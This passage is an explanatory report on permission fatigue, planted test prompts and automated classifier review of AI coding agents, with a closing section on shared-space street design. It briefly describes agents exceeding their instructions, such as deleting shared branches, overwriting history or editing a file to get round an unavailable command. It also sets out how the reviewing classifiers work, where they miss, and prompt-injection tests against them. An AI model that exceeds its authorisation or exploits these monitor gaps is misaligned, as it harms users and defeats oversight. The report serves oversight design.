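The software then compares the answer with the address on the outgoing email and holds the message if they differ. The question is useful because the user may know who ordered the chairs even if the software does not. "I don't know" is an important option because a user forced to guess would appear to have checked.

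If each question takes 15 seconds, the questions for all 14 invoices take three and a half minutes. If, as assumed earlier, one email in 50 goes to the wrong client and each mistake takes two hours to sort out, the batch would lose about 34 minutes to mistakes on average. The questions would save time if they caught more than about one mistake in ten.

Asking the user about only three of the 14 invoices gives much less protection than asking about all of them. If the agent has swapped two, three chosen at random will include at least one of those two only 40% of the time. Sampling can keep the user familiar with the work, but each irreversible action still needs its own check.

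Asking users to predict the result fails when they know too little to form an expectation, because they would only be guessing. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they usually had to trust the model about unfamiliar software libraries. Another released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that it "looked legit". Such users need a colleague who knows the subject, or an independent test of the code.

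Nobody has tested this invoice question. A trial should count the mistakes the question stops and record how confident people are about the ones they miss.

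## Testing attention with planted checks

Asking the user to choose a client for each invoice only helps if they think about the answer, and neither the vendor nor an employer can easily tell whether they do. Suppose a user sees 50 prompts each working day and one prompt in 5,000 is dangerous. They will see a dangerous prompt about every five months, which gives them almost no practice at spotting one. Until one appears, a user who approves everything without reading will do no visible harm.

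Approval rates alone don't show whether users are paying attention. Salerno and colleagues cite a finding that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts. Users could reach that rate by reviewing carefully, if nearly all the requests were harmless, or by clicking without looking.

A planted check is a harmless test item that looks like a real dangerous request. It gives users practice, and the share they stop estimates their catch rate. It most directly reduces habituation, because reading a prompt occasionally has a visible result. It does little about offsetting, and a user who passes every test may feel ready to delegate riskier work.

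### From insertion to feedback

Suppose the agent is emailing the March invoices. Between two real prompts, the software shows this one:

> **Email the full client list to a new address?**
>
> The file contains 212 names and bank details. You have never written to this address before.
>
> Allow / Reject

The user asked the agent to send each client one invoice, so they know enough to see that this is wrong. If spotting the problem took knowledge the user lacked, a miss wouldn't show whether they were paying attention.

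The software that displays the prompts should create the test itself, and neither button should run a command. Having the agent propose a dangerous action and then blocking it would be riskier, because a bug in the block would let the agent send the client list. The software should also keep the test and the user's answer out of the agent's records. Otherwise, an approval could make the agent more likely to share the list later.

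Feedback should appear as soon as the user answers or closes the window, because even a short delay could lead a worried user to phone clients or change passwords. A user who rejected the request sees one line confirming that it was a test, while one who allowed it learns that nothing was sent and which details should have led them to reject it.

Mitchell and colleagues, who call these planted errors "canaries", suggest that employers respond to a miss with a break, a change of task or retraining. Agent software could also hold any unsent emails the user has just approved and ask the user to review them again, since someone who missed the planted request may have missed a real problem a minute earlier.

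### Why people miss rare targets

The case for planted checks rests largely on research into visual search, in which people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray image. *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) reported that people become much less accurate when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes an artificial baggage-screening task in which the share of targets that people missed was four times as high when 1% of the images contained a target as when 50% did.

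Expertise does not protect people from this effect. According to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, specialists missed 30% of cancers in their normal clinical work, but only 12% when researchers showed them the same cancers in a set where cancer was common.

People are most likely to miss targets that are extremely rare. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches for illegal items in a game. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. A dangerous request that comes once in 5,000 prompts, or 0.02% of the time, would fall in the rarer group.

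Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that many of the misses were hasty responses that people corrected when given the chance. That would favour a short cancel window over planted checks. But Chen and Howe note that letting people correct themselves does not solve the problem in harder searches, and judging an agent's request is often hard.

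*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined results from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded more evidence before reporting one, but they were not reliably worse at telling targets from harmless items. The size of this shift is uncertain because small studies tended to report larger effects, which can be a sign of publication bias.

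If rarity mainly makes people reluctant to report a problem, planted checks should mainly make them more willing to report one. Users would stop more dangerous requests but also refuse more harmless ones. However, all this evidence comes from tasks in which people search images, and reading a sentence about a file and a recipient may work differently.

### Planted weapons in X-ray images

Airports have for years used a planted check called threat image projection. The X-ray machine adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture of a real passenger's bag. Hofer and Schwaninger explain in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* that the machine displays a message if the screener finds the fake item or fails to find it in time. It also displays one if the screener raises an alarm on a bag with no fake item, so the screener knows at once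 that the alarm may be real.

The idea is older than airport screening. *One year later*, by Schwaninger and Wales, quotes the psychologist Donald Broadbent, who wrote in 1964 that people had often suggested something similar for radar operators and factory inspectors. Many countries now require threat image projection, and airports also use it to identify weak screeners (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*).

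There is little public evidence that the system catches more real weapons. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, cite research in which airports with the system detected more threats than airports without it, and screeners said it made the job more engaging. But the airports may have differed in other ways, and the system's performance data are classified.

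Becker and colleagues tested the idea with students who looked for letters on a screen. In their final experiment, 81 people searched for a T or an O, each of which appeared in 10% of the ordinary displays. The researchers then added displays that always contained a target, usually the same letter. Detection of that letter in the ordinary displays rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. Detection of the other letter, which they planted less often, rose only from 66.9% to 69.9%, a difference that could be chance. In an earlier experiment, detection did not improve for a letter that they never planted. False alarms stayed very rare throughout, perhaps because a T is easy to recognise once you look at it.

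A quarter of the displays in these experiments were planted. A user who saw that many fake requests from an agent would probably switch the feature off, and the studies don't show whether planting one in 100 would affect detection.

Chen and Howe asked whether reviewers' time is better spent on planted targets than on a second review. In Australian breast screening, two radiologists read each image and a third settles disagreements. Chen and Howe simulated this system with volunteers and artificial images, then compared it with one in which a single person read each image and spent the time saved on planted ones. The planted images raised the share of images containing a target from 4% to 44%. The researchers told participants about the planted images because a clinic could not deceive its radiologists.

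The planted images appeared to raise both correct detections and false alarms. In the first of two experiments, people also took an average of 22.8 seconds to declare an image clear, up from 13.5. Chen and Howe found no convincing evidence that people had become better at telling targets from harmless shapes, and they did not recommend a clinical trial. They could easily have missed a modest improvement, because each experiment had only seven pairs of initial readers. Even so, an employer with time for many planted checks should consider using that time for a second approver on the riskiest actions instead.

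Becker and colleagues recommend giving feedback after planted items, partly because people who miss one otherwise never learn it was there. But Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every item was associated with a larger shift towards answering "no target", probably because it keeps showing people how rare targets are. An agent's interface should therefore explain planted checks afterwards but not show reassuring messages after ordinary approvals.

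### Failure training and simulated phishing

Designers could also let people experience failures before they start work. In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained people to use a system that diagnosed faults in a simulated plant. Some saw the system make wrong diagnoses during training, while others were only told that it could be wrong. Those who had seen wrong diagnoses checked its later advice more thoroughly, although the training did not eliminate complacency. This suggests that watching an agent make a convincing mistake in a practice session would probably teach users more than a disclaimer.

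Simulated phishing is a closer parallel to planted checks during work. A company sends its employees fake phishing emails and shows a short lesson to anyone who clicks. The employees are busy with something else when the email arrives, as an agent's user usually is when a prompt appears.

Two large field trials found that phishing training helped little, if at all. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2022) followed employees of a large company for more than a year and found that the training did not make them more resistant and seemed to make them more likely to fall for later emails. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) found that training at a large American healthcare organisation reduced failures only slightly.

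The adverse result could be a case of offsetting if employees took the lesson as a sign that the company was protecting them. Both trials mainly compared people who received different training after the same kind of simulated attack, so they cannot show whether the fake emails alone made anyone more careful. They do suggest that a page of advice after a missed check will achieve little. A second look at the user's own recent approvals is more concrete, but it could fail for the same reasons.

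### Measuring how well someone checks

Planted checks may be more useful for measurement than for training. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) describes how an organisation could plant known errors in work it has otherwise verified, then count how many its reviewers find.

A catch rate means little without the rate of false alarms, since someone who rejects everything catches every error. Gan and Gan therefore use a standard index of sensitivity:

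d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of planted errors that the reviewer rejects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items they reject. The function *z* converts each rate to a position on the bell curve, with 50% at zero. A reviewer who rejects 90% of planted errors and 5% of harmless items scores 1.28 + 1.64 = 2.92. A reviewer with the same hit rate who rejects 40% of harmless items scores only 1.28 + 0.25 = 1.53.

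Where a product also uses automated review, Gan and Gan's method calls for testing people with and without it. In their simulation, an organisation with an excellent automated checker stopped giving its staff practice. It detected 99.3% of errors while the checker worked, but its staff detected 21.5% just after it failed. An organisation with a weaker checker kept its staff in practice, and detected 86.8% of errors while the checker worked and 75.0% just after it failed. These results are simulated, but they show how testing people and software only together could hide a serious loss of human skill.

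Measuring one person's catch rate precisely takes more planted checks than most users will ever see. If someone catches nine out of ten, the 95% interval, roughly the range of true catch rates consistent with that result, runs from about 55% to 99.7%. A user whose true rate was 60% would catch nine or more about one time in 20. A reviewer who catches 90% of checks has a 65% chance of missing at least one of ten, so it would be unfair to discipline people for a single miss.

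At 50 prompts a day, with one planted check per 100 prompts, ten checks take 20 working days. A hundred checks would narrow the interval to between 82% and 95% for a user who caught 90 of them, but they would take most of a working year, and the user's attention may have changed by then.

Planted checks are better suited to judging an interface than an individual user, because results from many people are much more informative than results from one. If 50 employees each see ten checks and together catch 450 of the 500, the interval is about 87% to 93%, or somewhat wider if some employees are much better than others. A company could then find out within a month whether a new prompt design had caused a large fall in the catch rate.

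Planted checks also test only for the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant. A user may learn to spot unfamiliar recipients and still miss two swapped invoices. Gan and Gan acknowledge that an attacker can choose errors outside the tested kinds, and Becker and colleagues' results suggest that practice may not help users catch them. Testing more kinds of error improves coverage but makes each kind rarer. If one prompt in 100 is planted and the tests rotate through 20 kinds of error, each kind appears once in 2,000 prompts, or 0.05% of the time. That rate is well within the range where players of the search game missed most of the items.

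### When nearly every alarm is a test

A successful programme of planted checks can teach users that alarming requests are fake. Suppose again that one prompt in 100 is planted and one in 5,000 is truly dangerous. Over 5,000 prompts, the user sees 50 tests and one real danger, so about 98% of the alarming prompts (50 of 51) are tests.

A user who thinks "this is probably a test" may still reject the request, so the belief does no immediate harm unless rejecting it isn't enough. If a malicious web page has hijacked the agent, the user needs to stop the agent and find out what else it has done, but someone who assumes the request was a test will click "reject" and carry on. A few people may also approve the request because they are curious or think approving it will have no effect.

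As a partial remedy based on the airport system, the software should tell the user after every rejection whether the request was a test. If the request was real, the software should also offer to stop the agent and show its recent actions. This helps people who reject the request but not those who approve it.

Planting fewer checks would make real dangers a larger share of the alarms. But even to make planted checks and real dangers equally common, the software could plant only one check per 5,000 prompts. That is about one every five months, which is far too few to measure a reviewer's attention or keep them in practice. When real dangers are this rare, the software can't test reviewers often enough without making most alarms fake, so planted checks make most sense for reviewers who handle a very large number of requests or work where dangerous requests are more common.

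### What employers can do that vendors cannot

The checks themselves take little time. If each takes 40 seconds, including the feedback, a user who sees 100 a year loses a little over an hour. Extra caution could waste more time. If the checks led the same user to refuse one more harmless request in every 100, or about 100 more a year, and each refusal wasted two minutes, the user would lose over three hours.

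Resentment is harder to measure. People who fail a test may feel that their employer set out to trick them, especially if they were rushing to meet a deadline it had set. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance and that an employer may reuse the data in performance reviews. Eye tracking would raise the same concern, and it would show only that users looked at the prompt.

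Mitchell and colleagues also cite Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once people have a reason to aim for it. Employees who need a high catch rate can reject anything unusual or warn each other about the latest test. They may also learn to recognise the fakes. Riz à Porta and colleagues found that images in threat projection sometimes look unrealistic, which could reduce their value. Employees could just as easily spot a planted request that names a client that doesn't exist.

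An organisation can manage many of these problems. It can tell staff in advance that tests will occur, agree on who sees the results, and report them by team. It can also act on a poor result, for example by shortening shifts or cutting the number of prompts. For high-stakes work it could hold announced drills, as nuclear plants do. Gan and Gan note that licensed reactor operators in the United States must pass an operating test every year and practise specified abnormal events. A scheduled test involves no deception, but it measures what people can do when they are trying, so it cannot show whether they still read prompts during ordinary work.

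Someone who pays for an agent at home has no such arrangement. They rely on the prompts to be accurate about what the agent is about to do, so a vendor that sends a fake request has lied to them. The test may also frighten them or make them think the product is unsafe. A general notice in the terms of service would not fix this, because few customers would remember it when the prompt appeared.

Consumer products should make hidden tests optional and, by default, offer practice that is clearly labeled as practice. During setup, the software could show five permission requests from an imaginary invoice task, say that some are dangerous and ask the user which ones. Users who want hidden tests could turn them on, choose how often they appear and keep the results on their own device, though the people who do so will probably be those who already read permission requests.

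## Taking routine approval away from the user

Planted checks, like the four proposals before them, try to make users more careful. Automated review instead assumes that people can't stay attentive through a long run of harmless requests, so a safeguard should not depend on their attention. The software handles routine approvals and asks the user only about the few actions that need a decision.

There is a strong case for having a model review routine requests instead of the user. In the Consent Ledger study, people let many dangerous requests through even with the best interface. A reviewing model does not get tired, and it can check an agent that works overnight. When someone finds a weakness in the model, the vendor can fix it for every user at once. Getting a company's staff to read prompts more carefully means changing each person's habits, which the trials of phishing training suggest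 is hard.

The two best-documented examples are auto mode in Anthropic's Claude Code and Auto-review in OpenAI's Codex. Anthropic released auto mode as a preview on 24 March 2026, according to its *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

### How the reviewing model decides

Many actions in auto mode skip the reviewing model, which Anthropic calls the classifier. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from March, explains that reading and searching files needs no review because it changes nothing. Edits inside the project folder also skip the classifier, since developers can inspect them with version control. The classifier reviews nearly everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

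The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that they cannot lead the classifier to a bad decision. It also removes the contents of files and web pages, which might contain hostile instructions. A separate scanner checks that material and warns the agent about anything suspicious. These removals leave the classifier without some relevant facts. If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123", for example, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked up that name or invented it.

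The review has two stages. A fast filter leans towards blocking and stops 8.5% of harmless actions. A slower stage then reasons about whatever the filter flagged and releases most of it, which reduces false blocks to 0.4%. It also releases some dangerous actions, so on a set of real cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions, the miss rate rose from 6.6% after the filter to 17% after both stages. Anthropic accepted the extra misses to reduce needless blocks.

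More than 20 default rules cover actions such as mass deletion, sending internal data outside, disabling logs and changing shared systems. The classifier also checks whether the user authorised the specific action. A request to "clean up old branches" does not authorise the agent to delete branches on a shared server. A permission prompt takes only one click, but according to Anthropic's documentation, a user who wants to lift a block must name the action and the detail that makes it dangerous.

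Some blocks are hard denials. For example, the classifier should never approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do this must leave auto mode or run the command by hand. This matches the "refuse" rung on the ladder of friction.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and permission prompts return. This prevents an agent from trying variations until one gets through. But the user, who may have approved nothing for hours, now has to judge the actions that the classifier flagged as most suspicious. Approving the prompted action resumes auto mode.

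Codex runs actions in a sandbox, and an automatic reviewer checks only requests to go beyond it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and 720 needed review. The reviewer approved 713 and denied seven. Codex then found a safer alternative in four of the denied cases and asked the user about the other three. With manual approval, the user would have had to decide on all 720 requests.

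The table compares the two designs, using Anthropic's documentation and OpenAI's *Auto-review* guide.

| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What it reviews | Most actions except reading files and editing the project | Requests to cross the sandbox boundary |
| What the reviewer receives | The user's messages and the agent's actions | Those, plus the agent's visible messages and the results of its actions |
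| When repeated blocks stop it | Three in a row or 20 in a session | Three in a row or ten of the last 50 reviews within one turn |
| What happens then | Permission prompts return | The agent's turn ends |

Codex's reviewer receives the results of earlier actions, which lets it check more facts but also exposes it to any hostile text they contain. If too many routine actions need review, OpenAI advises users to improve the sandbox first. Auto-review is one of several layers of protection at OpenAI. Staff must run Codex inside a sandbox, and a network policy blocks unwanted destinations, according to the company's *Running Codex safely*.

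### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) presents the evidence behind the August change. Users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work. The contrast is more informative than the approval rate alone, but still ambiguous, because rejecting a plan may only mean the user prefers another approach. It does show that users often object when asked about something they understand and care about.

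To compare people with the classifier more directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in an artificial environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which had no effect if approved. The testers stopped 143 of these commands (13.6%), and the classifier stopped 937 (89%).

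| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

A tester and the classifier together would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. This is the best evidence for taking routine approval away from users, because someone who clicks through prompts while working adds almost nothing to a decent automated check.

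The testers' catch rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's stayed flat. The decline fits approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Those who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers. Even early in a session, before much fatigue could have set in, testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands, so breaks or fewer prompts would have solved only a small part of the problem.

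Testers had no project of their own to lose, and some may have thought a destructive command didn't matter in a test environment, so they were probably less careful than people working on their own code. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command and so had no chance to learn from a miss, whereas feedback helped the programmers in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues. People did better in other studies. In the Consent Ledger study, where dangerous requests were common and judging them was the whole task, people rejected 45% of them with the conventional prompt. That is still about half the classifier's rate, although the classifier judged different requests.

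The test may also have been easy for the classifier. Anthropic chose commands that were "clearly dangerous", and the swapped-in commands probably had little to do with the testers' tasks. Real agents tend to make less obvious mistakes, such as deleting something that seems to be in the way. Anthropic also reported no false-alarm rate for this experiment, and a reviewer that blocks everything would have scored 100%. The 0.4% rate from March suggests that the classifier doesn't block everything, but that figure came from Anthropic employees' own work.

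Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to such analysis. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had requested it. Serious harm meant damage at least as severe as deleting rows from a company's live database. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was higher with manual approval at every severity level tested.

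Users chose their own mode, so these groups may have been doing different work. In *Running auto mode in production*, a set of customer interviews published by Anthropic, Vorwerck (2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves auto mode and checks each action by hand when he works on live infrastructure. If many people do this, manual sessions will contain more opportunities for serious harm, however well users review them.

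The percentages also describe only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged auto mode sessions 2.6 times as often as manual ones, serious harm would be equally common in the two modes overall. The comparison is encouraging, but it can't show how much harm auto mode prevents.

### The actions that get through

The 17% miss rate from March is based on only 52 real cases, about nine of which got past the classifier, so the 95% interval is wide, at roughly 8% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but each change made the results worse overall.

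Anthropic wrote in the same post that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully approves every action. The August experiment does not contradict this, because it compared the classifier with people who mostly weren't reading what they approved. Careful reviewers may be rare, but they are the people most likely to be in charge of something valuable.

Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that automated review is better than constant confirmation, but notes that an 89% catch rate leaves 11% of dangerous actions unblocked. For example, if a company has 1,000 users whose agents each take 50 reviewed actions a day, and one action in 5,000 is dangerous, the classifier would miss one or two of the ten dangerous actions each day. It would also block about 200 harmless actions at its 0.4% false-positive rate, so roughly 96% of its blocks would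 be false alarms. This is tolerable because the agent usually deals with a block by itself. But a user who reviews the blocked actions to approve some of them would get used to finding nothing wrong, as users do with permission prompts.

Willison worries more about prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads. Anthropic commissioned a test from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against the latest Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review.

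That result probably reflects the models more than the classifier. With no permission checks, attacks on the Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so auto mode had almost nothing left to stop. The attackers had also prepared their attacks against an older Claude model and did not adapt them to the newer ones. The success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 19.03% without review to 5.83% with it, which is better evidence that automated review helps.

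A determined attacker would adapt. According to *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack in August on Claude Opus 5 in auto mode that worked in three of five runs. A variant worked in three of five runs in one set-up and four of five in another. Rehberger cautioned that these samples were too small to give a general success rate, but they show that zero successes in 720 attempts did not mean the problem was solved.

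An advantage of automated review is that the vendor can fix it. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic examples that had got past the classifier. Anthropic then gave the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository is public. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across all the attacks, including a set that Anthropic never saw. Sharing one classifier is also a risk, because an attacker who finds a blind spot can use it against every customer until the vendor notices.

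Two academic tests found much weaker protection on harder cases. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 requests where the user's goal was clear but the exact target or acceptable risk was not. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped. Over a third of the actions that changed something were edits inside the project, which skip the classifier. When its usual command was unavailable, an agent could get the same effect by editing a file. Of the actions the classifier did review, it missed 70.3% of those it should have stopped and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. Ji and colleagues do not regard their result as contradicting Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately chose ambiguous requests.

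*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looked at harm that a command's text does not reveal. For example, a developer might ask an agent to remove old build files with `make clean`, but the instructions stored in the project can make that command delete the entire source code. In 102 tasks with harm hidden inside a tool like this, 62.7% ended in damage under auto mode. On a broader set of 682 tasks, the figure was 14.8%, compared with 19.7% for an agent with no approval system. The experiment used a Chinese model, GLM-5.3-Flash, as the agent and an OpenAI model as the classifier, so these figures reflect auto mode's design more than the product that customers use.

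Wu and colleagues then replaced the classifier with Caper, a system that runs each command in a disposable copy of the workspace, records what it does and gives that record to the reviewing model. If the model rejects the result, Caper restores the earlier state. With the same agent and reviewing model, damage fell from 62.7% to 6.9% on the hidden-harm tasks, and from 14.8% to 10.0% on the broader set. Caper wrongly blocked 2.0% of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless, compared with 3.9% for auto mode. So the reviewing model did better when it was shown the consequences of commands and not just the commands, as the human participants did in the Consent Ledger study. Caper cannot try out sending an email, though, because it has to disconnect the workspace from the network.

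### Does automated review invite riskier work?

Auto mode meets most of Hedlund's conditions for offsetting. Users can see that it is on, they notice that the prompts have stopped, and they save time by giving the agent more to do. Anthropic also tells them that auto mode is safer than reviewing commands by hand, which may reassure them more than a shield icon would.

Customers describe delegating more. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, usually runs three or four sessions in parallel and once left an agent working from 10 p.m. until 5 a.m. A manager at Garner Health says employees see auto mode as "a weight off their shoulders" because they no longer monitor agents for hours. None of this proves that customers take more risk. Running experiments overnight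 may be safe, and Anthropic selected these customers for publicity.

The same people rely less on automation when the stakes are high. Zhou reviews Claude's comments on colleagues' code before they go out, and the Garner Health manager has configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Experienced users evidently understand that an automated check covers some risks better than others, but new users may not. Vonk (2026) chose auto mode for himself in June, and notes in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code* that a default also applies to everyone who never thought about it.

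When Vonk moved his work to auto mode, he also stopped using plan mode, in which the agent proposes a plan and waits for approval. If many users do the same, they will lose plan reviews, where people often object, as well as the prompts they nearly always approve. Auto mode also encourages Claude to keep working instead of asking clarifying questions. Users could then catch fewer misunderstandings, even if the classifier blocks more of the dangerous commands.

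More delegation can also cancel out a lower rate of harm per session. If the flagged-session figures reflected the true effect of auto mode, harm per session would fall by 62%, and total harm would return to its old level once users ran 2.6 times as many sessions of the same kind. The average user probably hasn't increased their use that much. Anthropic reports that auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans complete about 25% more pull requests. If sessions increased by the same 25%, total harm would still fall by about half. But the pull request figure doesn't measure whether the extra work is riskier, and people who adopted auto mode early may have been more productive anyway.

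Nobody has published a direct test, but a vendor could run one by randomly assigning new customers to manual approval or auto mode and counting serious harm per customer each month instead of per session. It could also have independent graders rate how much damage each delegated task could do. If auto mode customers suffered less harm in total, the extra delegation would be a benefit. If they suffered more, the vendor would need to limit what the agent can reach, because a better classifier might encourage customers to delegate even more.

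Willison already favours such limits because an agent without access to sensitive data or dangerous tools cannot do much damage if an attacker takes control of it. The limits also apply no matter how confident the user feels. The companies in Vorwerck's account use some of these limits alongside auto mode. Nuro's engineers block the most dangerous deletion commands, and Gusto gives its agents narrow permissions through a separate control system.

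### From programmers to everyone else

On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it would make auto mode the default for new sessions in most Claude apps the following week, again for the Pro, Max and Team plans. It had tested auto mode internally and with outside attackers, but noted that the data in its August article applied specifically to Claude Code.

Auto mode relies on habits that programmers have and other people often lack. It lets an agent edit project files freely on the assumption that the user can review and reverse the changes through version control. An accountant's folder of spreadsheets may have no version history. Programmers also usually know what a blocked command would have done, whereas somebody who uses Claude to organise a wedding may not know whether to override a block.

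People may also start using agents without deciding to. The day after the auto mode announcement, Anthropic said it had merged its chat app with Cowork, its agent for office tasks, for enterprise customers. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Merges Claude Chat and Cowork for Enterprise Users* (2026), a conversation now moves into a cloud sandbox when a task requires it, then returns to ordinary chat. The sandbox limits the harm from many mistakes, but users no longer choose an agent before delegating work to one.

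Anthropic kept more human approval in Claude Duet, an agent app for professionals and small businesses that it previewed on 21 October. Duet uses the same classifier as Claude Code, according to Inc. Russia, and a separate one protects sensitive data. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Launches Claude Duet, an Always-On AI Agent App* reports that the user must still approve every message, payment, signature and deletion. Duet will not trade securities or transfer money between accounts even with approval. This combines automated review with graded friction, and it seems a better model for the other apps than removing approval altogether. But approval fatigue could still return for a business that sends 50 messages a day.

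The invoice example shows why some approval has to remain. The user asked the agent to email 14 clients, so a command to send those emails matches the request. A classifier that never receives the invoices cannot detect that Harlow is about to get Hadley's invoice. Automated review can replace the prompts for reading, sorting and renaming files, but the user should still be the one to say which client ordered the 40 folding chairs.

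## What shared-space streets show about deliberately induced caution

All six proposals keep an agent's safeguards in place. A bolder idea is to remove protection that people can see, so that they sense the danger and look out for themselves. Several European towns have tried this on their streets since the 1990s, using a design called shared space. Their results help show whether removing visible protection makes people more careful, how long the effect lasts and who is worse off as a result.

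On a conventional street, a kerb separates pedestrians from cars, and signals, signs and painted lines show who goes first. Designers of a shared space remove most or all of these. Drivers, cyclists and pedestrians then use the same surface and negotiate who gives way, often through eye contact.

### Monderman's reasoning

Hans Monderman, a Dutch traffic engineer, developed the shared-space approach in the province of Friesland. Hamilton-Baillie and Jones (2005), two British advocates of the approach, say he distinguished two kinds of road. Motorways exist only to move traffic, so strict rules and separation suit them. People also shop, play and talk in village centres, so he wanted drivers there to behave like citizens among other citizens. He thought surroundings influence drivers more than rules do. For example, a driver on a farm lane covered in cowpats doesn't need a sign warning of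 cattle. Monderman believed needless signs cause accidents by relieving drivers of the need to think.

The design deliberately left right of way uncertain, because a driver who doesn't know who has it will slow down and look at the other people in the street. Joost Vahl, an earlier Dutch pioneer, concluded that "the only way to make a traffic junction safe, is to make it dangerous".

Shared-space streets use risk offsetting in reverse. If drivers with better brakes go faster, as the geographer John Adams argued, drivers who feel less protected should go slower. Adams told a shared-space conference in 2005 that risk compensation was essential to understanding why the designs worked.

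The approach depends on low speed. Hamilton-Baillie and Jones write that drivers make much less eye contact above about 20 mph. They also report that 5% of pedestrians die when a car hits them at 20 mph, 45% at 30 mph and 85% at 40 mph. Monderman accepted that design would not change the 15% of drivers who "will behave badly no matter what the rules are".

### Crashes before and after

Edquist and Corben (2012), in *Potential application of Shared Space principles in urban road design*, collected crash records from 18 sites. These five show how much the results vary:

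| Site | Vehicles a day | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laweiplein, Drachten | 18,000, later 22,000 | 31 crashes in 3 years, 4 with injuries | 4 in 3 years, none with injuries |
| Torenstraat junction, Drachten | 15,000 | 20 in 4 years, 1 with injuries | 37 in 8 years, 9 with injuries |
| Rijksstraatweg, Haren | 8,000 | 35 in 3 years, 3 with injuries | 17 in 3 years, none with injuries |
| De Brink, Oosterwolde | Unknown | 8 in 5 years, none with injuries | 9 in 3 years, 1 with a serious injury |
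| Christiansfeld, Denmark | Unknown | About 3 fatal or serious crashes a year | None in 3 years |

At the Laweiplein, the most famous success, crashes fell by 87% while traffic grew, and the average delay dropped from 50 seconds to between 15 and 30. But the engineers also replaced a signalled crossroads with a roundabout, which usually makes a junction safer even without shared space. The Dutch road-safety institute SWOV (2010) estimated that roundabouts built between 1999 and 2005 cut deaths and serious injuries by about 46%. In an earlier study of 201 roundabouts, SWOV found 47% fewer accidents of all kinds and 71% fewer casualties.

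An average roundabout would therefore have cut the Laweiplein's 31 crashes to about 16, but there were only four. Something else seems to have helped, possibly the shared-space design. There were too few injury crashes to confirm this, because an average roundabout would have cut them from four to about one, which is too close to zero to distinguish from it.

Christiansfeld has the most striking record, but its engineers redesigned a junction with a high casualty rate, so part of the improvement may be regression to the mean. If 100 junctions each average three serious crashes a year, about three of them will have seven or more in a given year by chance. If a council redesigns those three, their crashes will probably fall the next year whatever it builds. Three years without a serious crash would be very unlikely if Christiansfeld's true rate had stayed at three a year, so the junction probably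 did become safer, though perhaps by less than the recorded drop.

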